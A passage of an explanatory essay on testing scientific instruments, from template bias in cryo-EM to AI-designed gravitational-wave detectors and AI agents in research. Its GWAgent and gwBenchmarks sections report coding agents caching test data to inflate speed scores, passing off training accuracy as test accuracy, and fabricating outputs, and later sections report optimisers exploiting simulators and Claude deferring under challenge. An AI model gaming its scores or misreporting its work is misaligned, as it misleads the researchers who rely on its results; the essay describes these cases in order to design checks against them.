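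The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904. Blondlot used an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum, and located its bright lines by moving a thin phosphorescent strip along a scale. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the readings continued as before. He described another test in a letter to *Nature* that month. He put his hand in and out of the path of the rays, and the observers never correctly judged from the brightness of a screen when it was there.

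Blondlot's own theory ruled out a spectrum without a prism, so Wood's result counted even for people who believed in N-rays. Strictly, the missing prism showed only that the positions of the lines came from the observer's expectations. The test with the hand was more damaging because it tested whether the observers could detect the rays at all. A French journal later offered Blondlot two sealed boxes, one holding steel, which he thought gave off N-rays, and the other lead. He declined, saying that the phenomena were too delicate for such a test.

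### Einstein in the noise

Blondlot's expectations were in his head. In other cases they are in the software, where a careful and honest observer can easily miss them.

In electron cryomicroscopy, or cryo-EM, biologists freeze many copies of a molecule in a thin layer of ice and photograph them with an electron beam. They keep the beam weak to avoid destroying the molecules, so each picture is mostly noise. To reduce the noise, they find thousands of copies, line up the pictures and average them. A program often does the lining up by comparing each picture with a template, an image of what the molecule should look like.

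Suppose the pictures contain only noise and the template is a photograph of Albert Einstein. The program shifts each picture to wherever it best matches the photograph. The average of the shifted pictures then looks like Einstein.

This became a serious matter in 2013, when a group published the three-dimensional structure of an HIV protein in PNAS. PNAS then published four more papers about it. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024) write in *Einstein from Noise* that the main question was whether the pictures contained biological information or only noise. In *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, Yin and Ling (2026) recount that Richard Henderson explained how choosing particles with a template can produce plausible three-dimensional maps from noise, and that Marin van Heel demonstrated the effect on random-noise images.

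Because noise could produce such a result, a map resembling the template was no longer good evidence for the protein. As with Levine's simulation of Weber's thresholds, this did not prove that noise had produced the result. The group needed a feature of the map that the template could not have supplied.

Henderson also helped devise a way to measure the problem in real data, described in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013). The method is to replace the fine detail in the pictures with noise, keep the coarse detail and repeat the whole analysis. Any fine detail on which two halves of the altered data agree must come from the processing. If the agreement is 0.6 with the original pictures and 0.2 with the altered ones, the corrected figure is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

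### Why more data make it worse

The effect comes from keeping the best of many tries. For example, a program might compare a template of 100 by 100 pixels with noise pictures of the same size. It measures the match by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding the products. The template is scaled so that the match with pure noise has a standard deviation of 1. At any one position, the match is as likely to be negative as positive and averages zero.

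But the program tries *M* positions and keeps the best. The chance that a single match exceeds some value *t* falls roughly as exp(−*t*²/2), so about *M* exp(−*t*²/2) of the tries will exceed it. That number drops to one when *t* = √(2 ln *M*), so the best match is roughly that size. With 10,000 positions the formula gives 4.3 standard deviations, a little above the true average of about 3.9.

A match of 3.9, spread over 10,000 pixels, adds only about 0.04 times the template's typical contrast to each pixel. The noise in each pixel is 1, so nobody could see Einstein in a single picture. Averaging *N* pictures reduces the noise to 1/√*N* per pixel but leaves the 0.04 unchanged, because the program has lined up that part in every picture.

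| Pictures averaged | Template, per pixel | Noise, per pixel | Correlation of the average with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.003 | above 0.99 |

Without the alignment, the correlation would stay at around 0.01 no matter how many pictures went into the average. A researcher who treats a sharper image as a sign of a real molecule will therefore become more confident in a false conclusion as the data accumulate.

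The table assumes that the matches at different positions are independent. For a photograph of a face they are not, since a face moved by one pixel still looks much like itself. Balanov and colleagues proved a more general result about the waves that add up to make any picture. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. With ordinary random noise, the phases in the average approach those of the template, with a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. The strengths may differ, so the average is not an exact copy, but it still looks like Einstein because phases largely determine where the edges and outlines are. For other kinds of noise the phases may not converge, but the average still correlates positively with the template.

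Molecules in ice also point in different directions, and a microscope records each one as a flat picture. Yin and Ling studied a simplified version of this problem, with sets of points in place of molecules. When the data are pure noise, the average keeps the template's main directions but may stretch or shrink it along them. When the data contain a weak signal and the template has at least as many dimensions as the pictures, halving the signal cuts its effect on the average to about a quarter. A faint molecule therefore hardly changes the picture that the template would have produced from noise alone, so proving that the ice contains some protein would not show that the map is right.

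Outside microscopy, *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes* (2026) describes the same bias in any analysis that lines up noisy curves before averaging them. Smoothing the curves first reduces the bias but leaves them less well aligned.

### Choosing which noise to keep

A template can do harm even earlier, during particle picking, when a program selects the parts of a photograph that appear to contain molecules. *Structure from Noise* (Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory, 2025) examines this step. The program compares the template with every patch of the photograph and keeps the patches whose match exceeds a threshold.

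With a threshold of 4 standard deviations, about one patch of noise in 32,000 passes by chance. A photograph of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels has about 4 million overlapping patches, so roughly 130 pass for each template before the program removes overlaps. Each passes because it looks a little like the template. The team picked 200,000 patches from pure noise, then sorted and averaged them with a standard program, RELION, without giving it any template. The averages closely resembled the molecule the team had used as the picking template, whether that was a ribosome from the malaria parasite or an enzyme called beta-galactosidase.

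They then added 200 real molecules, all beta-galactosidase, to each simulated photograph, with noise 25 times as strong as the signal (measured by variance). When they picked with the correct template, the final map had a correlation of 0.69 with the true structure. When they used the ribosome as the template, the correlation fell to 0.59 and the map became a mixture of the two molecules. They chose such different molecules to make the effect easy to see, and note that a wrong template would be harder to notice if it resembled the true molecule.

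### Training data as a template

An instrument that uses a trained neural network may contain no template that anyone could inspect, but its training examples play a similar role. During training, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. When a new input is clear, the output mostly follows it. But many outputs would fit a weak or incomplete input, and the network tends to produce one that resembles its training examples.

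Topaz is a neural network that many laboratories use to pick particles. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory ran the pretrained version on images of pure noise. The average of the patches it picked had a faint round feature in the middle, while randomly chosen patches averaged to almost nothing. The team also split the noise images into two halves, picked patches from each half separately, and built a three-dimensional map from each. The two maps agreed well, whereas maps built from randomly picked patches did not.

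Biologists use agreement between two halves of the data as a standard check on a map. The check failed here because the same picker had chosen the patches in both halves, so both could contain the same errors. Similarly, examining many specimens didn't settle the argument over mesosomes because they had all been fixed.

To measure the influence of the examples, the team trained Topaz further in two ways and gave both versions the same kind of noisy photographs of beta-galactosidase.

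| Molecule in the extra training | Correlation of the map with the true structure | Finest reliable detail |
|---|---|---|
| beta-galactosidase | 0.24 | 6.8 pixels |
| ribosome | 0.08 | 17.1 pixels |

The map from the second version had clear ribosome-like features, although there were no ribosomes in the photographs. The photographs were simulated with very strong noise, so the figures are not an error rate for ordinary laboratory use. In the pure-noise test, the team also accepted patches that Topaz rated at least 25 per cent likely to be particles, instead of the default 50 per cent. They note that users often lower the threshold for difficult data.

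Learned instruments can also remove real details. To shorten an MRI scan, technicians collect fewer measurements and a network reconstructs the picture from them. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) tested one such network by pasting details into brain scans, including blood vessels, a cyst and a mass, chosen so that the smaller set of measurements hardly changed. The reconstructions generally looked like the scans without the additions. If a patient really had that mass, the picture would show normal brain tissue there.

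The error arose partly because the measurements contained very little information about the mass. An older method might have left a blur that alerted the radiologist, but the network filled the gap with plausible tissue. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday et al., 2026) reproduces examples of both kinds of error from earlier papers, one in which the reconstruction added a groove to an image of a brain and another in which it removed a cartilage tear from an image of a knee. Li and Rosellon-Inclan (2025), in *CHEM*, found convincing but false features in astronomical images that a network had sharpened. They could identify these by comparing them with the true images, which an astronomer looking at a new galaxy does not have.

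### What earned NMR its trust

Such failures raise the philosophical question of whether scientists need new standards or only need to apply the old ones properly. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that learning changes what a measurement is. A traditional instrument follows a fixed rule that its designers can justify from physics, and scientists interpret its readings afterwards. In a learned instrument, part of the interpretation happens inside the measurement, because the training examples and the choice of model help determine what the instrument measures. Two networks trained differently can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. The people who build learned instruments are often not experts in the subject, and the scientists who use them often cannot see the training data.

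Methods for explaining a network's output can show which parts of an image influenced the result, but as Žliobaitė points out, they may not show whether the result is a valid measurement.

She perhaps draws the contrast too sharply. To measure the speed of a nerve impulse, Helmholtz also had to infer the muscle's delay from the needle's deflection. But he could list his assumptions and test them one at a time. Nobody wrote down the assumptions in Topaz, so users have to work them out from its behavior.

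In *Instrumental Perspectivism*, Mitchell (2019) argues that the old standards are enough. Her example is nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which locates the atoms in a protein from the radio signals their nuclei emit in a strong magnetic field. An attempt in 1936 produced no measurable signal, and a 1941 report of signals from hydrogen in water did not replicate well enough. Two laboratories succeeded in 1946, and researchers obtained the first NMR spectrum of a protein in 1957. Mitchell puts the turning point in 1970, when Kurt Wüthrich showed that NMR and X-rays could give similar structures for proteins, even though NMR used proteins in solution and the X-ray method used crystals.

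By her account, scientists came to trust NMR because they had a good theory of the instrument and because its results were repeatable and agreed with those of a very different method. She argues that people should judge machine learning the same way.

This standard is sensible, but it is harder for learned instruments to meet than Mitchell's comparison suggests. She says that scientists can use NMR to choose between rival structures because its theory concerns atomic nuclei in general and favours no particular protein, but a picker trained on ribosomes favours a particular answer. Repeatability is also weaker evidence here, as the two matching maps from noise show. The remaining checks are agreement with a different method, which is often unavailable for a new target, and null tests, which are usually available.

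### "WORKFLOW COMPLETE"

AI systems now write analysis programs as well as serving as parts of them. *Simulation-grounded agentic AI for discovering interpretable gravitational-wave surrogates* (Islam, Wadekar and colleagues, 2026) describes GWAgent, a procedure in which an AI coding agent, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, writes and revises a program without a person directing each step. The program had to be a fast substitute for a slow simulation of the gravitational waves from two black holes on elongated orbits.

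The final version calculated a wave about 8.4 times as fast as the original software did, and after a final correction its phase stayed within about 0.2 radians of the simulation. Some earlier versions were useless. They should have taken the frequency of the wave from a circular orbit, adjusted it by a calculated fraction, and added up the adjusted frequency over time to get the phase. Instead they added up the fraction itself, which produced phase errors between 100 and 10,000 radians, or about 16 to 1,600 cycles. These versions still ran normally, wrote their output files and finished with the message "WORKFLOW COMPLETE".

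The message was worthless as evidence because it appeared whether or not the physics was right, like Blondlot's lines with and without the prism. The error could be seen only by comparing the program's wave with the reference simulation. After these failures, the team made this comparison routine by adopting a loop that ran every change the agent proposed, scored the result against the simulation, and kept the change only if it met criteria people had set beforehand.

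Scoring does not help if an agent can raise its score without doing better work. One agent made its program look faster by storing data from the cases used in the speed test, and the advantage vanished on new cases. Others reported their accuracy on training examples as accuracy on unseen ones, despite explicit instructions to keep the two apart. The team therefore deleted or regenerated stored data before every speed test, and kept people in charge of checking which examples each score came from.

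A related benchmark, *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026), gave fifteen configurations of AI agents eight tasks from gravitational-wave research. A separate program, rather than the agents themselves, scored the work on the complete set of test cases. Two configurations failed checks on whether their submissions followed the rules. Among the others, the evaluation found agents that had tested only some of the cases, replaced the required measure with another, or fabricated outputs.

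### Null tests for a learned instrument

Four kinds of test need no access to a network's inner workings.

- Give it pure noise. The noise should have the same statistics as the real background, and the threshold should be the one used for real data. Then carry the results through the whole analysis, because the faint circle in Topaz's picks became a problem only when thousands of them went into a map. Randomly chosen patches provide the comparison.
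- Shuffle the labels and train it again. If the examples are scans marked "cancer" or "healthy", assign the marks at random. A large network can memorise even random marks, so only its score on unseen scans matters, and that should fall to chance. With 100 unseen scans, half of each kind, chance gives about 50 right answers, give or take 5. A score of 65 would suggest that information about the answers is leaking into the test, for instance because some of the "unseen" scans were also in the training set.
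- Alter the input and see whether the output follows. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how a network can sort medical images correctly by using non-medical information that has got into them by mistake. Shuffled labels would not reveal this, because shuffling breaks the link between that information and the diagnosis too. Covering the tumour might. If the network still answers "cancer", it is relying on something else. The reverse test is to add a feature, as with the pasted cyst, and check that it appears in the result.
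- Try cases outside the training range. GWAgent's examples stopped at an eccentricity of 0.5 (0 is a circle), and its formula may not hold for more elongated orbits. Someone can simulate a few of those and compare. If the error grows while the output looks as confident as before, users will need a separate check that each new case lies within the range.

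## Checking an instrument that an AI has designed

An AI may design an instrument using ordinary parts, such as lasers and mirrors, that obey accepted physics, but arrange them so oddly that experts cannot say why the instrument should work. Until somebody builds it, most of the evidence comes from a simulator, a program that computes how it would behave. An error in the simulator does more harm here than in ordinary engineering because the AI searches a huge number of designs for those with the best computed scores, and some may score well only because of the error.

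The main example is Urania, a program that designs gravitational-wave detectors. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari described it in a 2023 preprint, *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, and *Physical Review X* published the work in 2025. Urania adjusts numbers to improve a score. It is not a trained network and has no theory of its own, so its physics comes from Finesse, the simulator that LIGO physicists developed and that most detector designers use.

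### A grid that can become almost any detector

Physicists could arrange the lasers, mirrors and beam splitters of LIGO's detectors in many other ways. Krenn and colleagues' formula gives 225 layouts for one laser and three mirrors or beam splitters, 59,759 for five parts, and more than a billion for eight.

Nobody could search that many layouts one at a time, so the team created a single adjustable layout that can turn into most of the others. It is a square grid in which each cell contains four mirrors around either a beam splitter or a Faraday isolator, which routes light differently depending on the light's direction. Light enters from three sides of the grid, and a detector sits on the fourth. If Urania makes a mirror almost perfectly transparent, light behaves as though the mirror were not there, so changing the settings also changes the layout. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings,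 and a five-by-five grid has up to 463. One choice of settings reproduces LIGO Voyager, a design physicists had already proposed for the next generation of detectors.

For each choice of settings, Finesse computes the detector's noise at 100 frequencies, relative to how strongly the output responds to a gravitational wave. Urania searches for settings that minimize the average logarithm of these values. It also penalizes designs that would damage their own parts, for example by putting more than 10 milliwatts of light on the photodetector.

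The search works as follows.

1. Fill a pool with thousands of settings, most of them random.
2. Pick settings from the pool, favouring the better ones, and change each slightly at random.
3. Improve about 1,000 of them in parallel by repeatedly moving the numbers in whichever direction raises the score.
4. Replace the original whenever the result is better.
5. Meanwhile, try removing parts that make no difference, and add the simpler versions to the pool.

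The project took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. Scores stayed nearly level for long periods and then jumped when the search found a new arrangement.

### The computed gains

Urania's designs could have beaten Voyager simply because they were better tuned. To prevent this, the team first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each frequency range. The preprint reports 50 designs that outperformed the optimised Voyager, although its counts for the separate ranges add up to 59.

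| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Designs | Largest gain over optimised Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general use | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| distant early black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| neutron stars just after merging | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

The average gain over a range is smaller, at 1.6 for the best supernova design and 4.1 for the best neutron-star design. Even a moderate gain in sensitivity would matter a great deal to astronomers. A wave's strength is inversely proportional to distance, so a detector 4.1 times as sensitive can detect the same source 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space about 69 (4.1³) times as large. The group's web page, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, which describes the published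 version, gives a lower figure of about 50, equivalent to an average gain of 3.7.

Rana Adhikari, one of Urania's creators, claims a smaller gain for the existing LIGO. He says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that an idea from the program would have made LIGO 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive if it had been used from the start. That would have increased the volume of space LIGO could survey by a third to a half.

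Nobody appears to have built any of the Urania designs, so all these gains are computed.

### Designs that exploit the simulator

When Krenn and colleagues used fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced designs they call pathological, with very narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies where Finesse calculated the score. Such a detector would score well but miss most of the waves at frequencies in between. Ten evenly spaced points between 800 and 3,000 Hz leave gaps of about 244 Hz, and 100 points leave gaps of about 22 Hz. More points make such designs harder to produce but do not rule them out, so a checker should recompute each winning design's score at frequencies the search never used.

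Other optimisers behave the same way. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases of AI systems finding unexpected solutions. In one, agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated room learned to angle a ramp into a corner so that it went through the wall and their opponents could no longer use it. In another, researchers trained a controller inside a neural network that imitated the video game *Doom*. The controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from ever firing, which worked only because the imitation was inaccurate.

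Physicists now also use neural networks to imitate Finesse, because Finesse is slow. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a million random designs, then searched for designs that it rated highly. With a grid of nine cells, they reached a chosen sensitivity in about 3 hours 24 minutes, compared with more than 32 hours using Finesse alone. But changing a single part can alter a detector's computed properties by up to ten orders of magnitude, so the network could easily be badly wrong about an extreme design. The team therefore ran the designs it rated highest through Finesse, added the results to the training examples and repeated the process for five rounds. Checking designs this way catches the network's errors, but not any errors in Finesse itself.

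Even small random errors can mislead a large search. Suppose that 10,000 designs are all exactly as good as the baseline, and that the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically 10 per cent. The top-ranked design will look about 39 per cent better than the baseline. If somebody recomputes it in a second simulator with unrelated errors, the advantage will on average vanish. But if half the variance of the errors comes from an approximation that both simulators use, the design will still look about 19 per cent better in the second. Errors of this size could not make an ordinary detector look four times as sensitive, but a single large mistake, like the one about narrow resonances, could.

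### A second simulator and the missing noise

A second simulator is therefore the natural place to start, provided it works differently from the first. Krenn (2025) presents one that is newer and much faster than Finesse, but it closely follows Finesse and treats light as plane waves. Comparing the two could expose a programming mistake, but not how much light a real detector would lose because its beams have the wrong shape, since neither calculation would include that loss.

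The next step is to add sources of noise that the search left out. The preprint and the web page differ on which sources these were.

| Source of noise | 2023 preprint | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| quantum noise, from the randomness of light | in the score | in the score |
| fluctuations in the laser's frequency and power | in the score | left out |
| thermal motion in the mirrors' coatings | in the score for some designs, calculated afterwards for three others | in the score |
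| ground vibration | in the score for some designs | left out |
| control of the mirrors' alignment | left for later study | left out |

The difference could come from changes made before publication or a mistake on the web page. The page also describes Urania as computing exact gradients (the directions in which to change the numbers), but Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues say that Finesse cannot supply them. Anyone checking the designs should rerun them from the team's public collection, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, instead of relying on either description.

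Krenn and colleagues simplified three designs and found that those with short cavities, where light bounces between closely spaced mirrors, had "unacceptably high" thermal noise. They therefore raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. A longer cavity lets the beam cover more of each mirror, which averages out more of the random motion in the coating. Even with longer cavities, the general-purpose design needs better coatings than Voyager's to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. According to the web page, however, thermal noise stays below quantum noise in all three designs.

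### Parts that are slightly wrong

Every real mirror differs a little from its specification, so a checker should also find out how much error a design can tolerate. Krenn and colleagues changed the parameters of the three simplified designs one at a time, by 1 per cent and then by 0.1 per cent. After each change they readjusted the settings an operator could adjust in a working detector, such as the laser power. This recovered most of the lost sensitivity, but a few parts had to be almost exactly right. In the general-purpose design, the beam splitter where the arms meet lets through 4.8 per cent of the light, and a change of 0.1 per cent would raise that only to 4.8048 per cent.

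Several small errors can do more damage together than any one alone, so the team also changed every parameter at once by random amounts, 100 times per design at each of three error sizes. Sensitivity fell, but the team did not consider the drop unreasonable. These results would be more reassuring if Urania had scored designs on their tolerance for error. It scored them only on how well they perform when every part is perfect, which tends to favour delicate designs.

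### Simplifying a design until somebody can explain it

Adhikari told Quanta that the first designs were "just a mess", with no symmetry, and incomprehensible to people. To make sense of them, the team set each mirror or beam splitter in turn to let through as much or as little light as possible, and kept the change if it barely affected the sensitivity. They then removed unnecessary gaps between parts, replaced groups of mirrors with single ones and optimised what was left.

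Simplifying a design can make it less sensitive. The simplified neutron-star design, which people can explain, is half as sensitive as the original, so it can search only an eighth of the volume of space. By the preprint's figures, that reduces the gain over Voyager from 69 times to about 9. The headline figure of 69 therefore applies to a complicated design that nobody has fully explained.

The team also learned how the designs work by changing one thing at a time. Most of the designs they examined send laser light into each arm from its far end, instead of splitting one beam at the corner as LIGO does. When they gave the general-purpose design Voyager's arrangement instead, its response to a gravitational wave stayed the same, so the unusual arrangement was not the source of that design's extra sensitivity. It does have practical advantages, such as allowing weaker lasers.

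In the supernova design, light bounces between two mirrors that weigh only 10 grams each, so it pushes them noticeably. The team switched off this effect in the simulator, Finesse, by making the mirrors infinitely heavy. Comparing the two versions showed that the push amplifies the signal about a thousand times while adding only a little quantum noise. This is good evidence about why the design works in Finesse, but it doesn't test whether Finesse calculates the push correctly.

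In 2026 Sören Arlt and colleagues introduced a method that makes designs easier to explain by writing readable computer code for a whole family of experiments, instead of producing one layout at a time. A physicist can read the code, run it for the smallest experiment in the family and check the result by hand. If the same code also works for larger experiments, it is unlikely to depend on a quirk in one calculation.

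### Building the strange design

Mario Krenn, Urania's lead author, had encountered the problem of strange designs years earlier in quantum optics. In 2014 he wrote MELVIN, a program that assembled virtual experiments from the parts in his laboratory and calculated what each would do to light. He was looking for complex forms of entanglement, in which several photons (particles of light) share one quantum state. He gave the program two crystals, each able to make a pair of photons that match in one of three ways. A week later, MELVIN had found a state with ten dimensions, although Krenn had assumed that the maximum was nine (3 × 3).

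A result that breaks a supposed limit looks the same as one obtained by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that he and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, spent days working out what had happened. The limit was wrong because it rested on Krenn's assumption that each crystal would make one pair of photons. In MELVIN's design, either crystal could make all four photons, and the arrangement of their paths hid which one had. Leonhard Mandel had used the same trick in the early 1990s, but Krenn did not know about it and nobody had connected it with entanglement. Krenn and his colleagues extended the idea by hand and found a link to graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Several laboratories have since confirmed some of the resulting predictions.

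Arlt, then Krenn's student, used a later program, PyTheus, to look for a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. Zeilinger and his colleagues had proposed a method in 1993, but the program's design looked nothing like theirs, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. His team then analysed the design mathematically, without relying on the program, and found that it should work. In December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment directly from the design and that it worked.

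This is much stronger evidence than Urania has so far, because a real experiment does not reproduce a simulator's mistakes. But it concerns a different program and an experiment that fits on a table. A table-top version of a Urania design could not detect gravitational waves, but it could show whether the light behaves as Finesse predicts when somebody moves a mirror by a known amount. Physicists could also build only the most unusual part of a design, which for the supernova design would be the 17-metre cavity with the 10-gram mirrors.

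Even when an instrument is physically built, an optimiser can exploit conditions in the laboratory. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which a program rewired a physical circuit to produce a steady electrical rhythm. One circuit scored almost perfectly but produced no steady rhythm when the researchers examined it. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, which were stable enough to pass a test lasting two thousandths of a second. Moving the circuit to another room or testing it for longer would have exposed the problem.

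A design can also pass its test legitimately and still be unusable. In a fusion experiment in Switzerland, a neural network learned to hold hot plasma steady by controlling magnetic coils. It succeeded partly by using coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the AI researchers never to use the coils that way again. Nobody had included mechanical strain in the objective, because no human engineer would have used them like that.

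### A circular check in a collider design

Some mistakes are in the plan for using an instrument, and a simulator may not reveal them. In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), Charles Young, a physicist at the SLAC laboratory in California, describes a long conversation with Anthropic's AI model Claude about a particle detector for a proposed collider near Geneva. Young let Claude propose a complete detector and then questioned the design part by part.

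One part, a ring around the beam, measures luminosity, which is how intensely the two beams collide. It counts electrons and positrons scattered at small angles. The count depends on both the luminosity and the range of angles the ring covers, so the ring must not move. Claude suggested watching the count to check that the ring had not moved. Young pointed out that this was circular, because if the count changed, either the luminosity or the ring's position could have changed, and it would be impossible to tell which from the count alone.

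Most of the particles strike near the ring's inner edge, 150 millimetres from the beam. If that edge shifts outwards by 7.5 thousandths of a millimetre, the count changes by 1 part in 10,000, which is all the error the experiment can allow. An aluminium support would expand by about that much if it warmed by 2 °C. If the ring expands evenly, the pattern of hits looks the same, whereas a sideways shift would make it lopsided.

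The report that came out of the conversation recommends measuring the ring's position directly with separate sensors. It also suggests comparing the count with the number of particles scattered at wide angles into the main detector. This second check is independent but slow. A month of data, about 70 million events, gives a precision of roughly 1 part in 10,000. Comparing results at different beam energies requires 1 part in 100,000, which would take ten billion events, or about 12 years.

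Young concludes that AI analysis would contain significant errors if nobody checked it. He also noticed that Claude usually backed down when he challenged it and seldom raised a problem he had not asked about. That makes it a poor independent reviewer, since it tends to miss whatever the questioner misses. The study is weaker evidence about AI reviewers in general, because Claude had no access to the web and ran no detailed simulations, and Young did not ask a second AI system to check Claude's work.

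### Whether anyone has to understand the design

*AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reports that many of the tricks used by the AI Urania are still "completely alien" to the researchers. In it, Krenn says people's task is now to understand what the machine has done. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that physicists will need new tools to understand and use such designs.

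Physicists can trust the readings of a Urania detector without knowing why its layout is more sensitive than Voyager's. They need a model of how the detector responds to a gravitational wave, and ordinary optics supplies one for any Urania design, however tangled. Anyone who has measured the mirrors and distances can calculate the expected output for a given wave. A learned instrument such as Topaz offers less than this, and astronomers had less when they accepted Jupiter's moons. Once a detector was built, its operators could test it by pushing the mirrors with a laser, as LIGO's operators do, and by comparing its records with those of a second detector. If it passed these tests, it would be unreasonable to reject its readings because the layout looks odd.

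Understanding how a detector works matters more before it is built. Physicists can't calibrate a design that exists only on paper, and a detector with arms several kilometres long is too expensive to build just to see whether it works. An explanation gives them a second way to reach the same conclusion, as the mathematical analysis of the PyTheus design did. It also helps them decide what to test. If Bird and Layzell had realised that part of their circuit's wiring was acting as an aerial, they would have known to test it with the computers switched off.

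Experts' first impressions are a much poorer guide. Krenn at first thought the PyTheus design was wrong, and Adhikari says that if a student had brought him one of Urania's designs, he would have called it ridiculous. A design that makes no sense to an expert needs more checking, but a rule against using anything people did not yet understand would have excluded an experiment that works.

A convincing explanation can also be wrong or incomplete. The preprint attributes the general-purpose design's low quantum noise mainly to a long cavity that filters the light on its way out. According to the web page, the design cancels an effect of the arms that would otherwise narrow the range of frequencies it can detect. The two explanations may be compatible, but they suggest different experiments. Before simulating a shorter filter cavity or one with a mirror removed, physicists could write down what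 each explanation predicts.

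## When the instrument rests on an AI's own untested theory

Physicists can check Urania's designs against ordinary optics because the program took its physics from people. They lose that option if an AI also proposes the theory the instrument depends on. In the hardest case, one AI system proposes a theory that predicts something nobody has observed, designs an instrument to detect it, and writes the program that analyses the readings. The same mistaken assumption could then enter all three, and the result might look like a successful prediction.

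Suppose an AI proposes a new kind of particle that passes through the Earth and occasionally leaves a little energy in matter. The AI designs a detector, a one-kilogram crystal cooled almost to absolute zero, in which each such particle should cause a brief pulse of heat. It predicts five pulses a day and writes a program to pick them out of the noise, and the program finds five a day. The particle may exist, but the crystal could also be cracking slightly in its clamps, and the program may be picking out the cracks whose heat pulses resemble the predicted ones.

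### How far this has happened

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have reported an AI system that did all three things, though separate systems have done parts of the work. Urania designs instruments, and GWAgent's agents write analysis programs. An older robot, Adam, tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes. It chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis.

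King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam and grades such systems from 0 to 5 by how little people intervene. A level 3 system runs experiments and updates its model, but people set the question and the available actions. Only a level 5 system creates new concepts and experimental methods, as the hard case requires. King writes that people still largely determine the instruments of present systems, which "rarely invent new experimental technologies". Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

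### The enzyme system that 950 agents found

A much-discussed claim from September 2026 shows which checks people apply in practice. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that agents running the company's model Claude, with only high-level direction from scientists, had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company calls it ART. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits next to a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, a layout resembling that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing.

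*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions. The agents gathered about 200,000 clusters of related enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people. One agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA, then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The result went through several checks.

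| Check | Who did it | Independent of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| review of each task | a second Claude agent | no |
| comparison with known systems and the literature | a Claude agent | only the material it searched |
| review of the 19 reports | people | yes |
| laboratory test of whether the repeats are copied into short RNAs | people | yes |
| search for these RNAs in published data from one virus | Anthropic's team | the data, yes |

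The last two checks are the most convincing. In the published data, the short RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. These checks support the claim that the repeats exist and that the virus makes RNA from them. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues also suggest that the RNAs direct the enzyme, but they have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or acts on those RNAs.

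No instrument in the study depends on that suggestion. DNA sequencers work the same way whether or not the RNAs direct the enzyme. ART would become the hard case if Claude designed a sensor that worked only if the suggestion was true, and then used the sensor's readings as evidence for it.

Biologists disagreed about how much the agents had achieved. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) reports that Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biology. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post by another biologist, who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The critic is right that the work doesn't establish what the cluster does, but this objection concerns the importance of the result and gives no reason to doubt the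 repeats.

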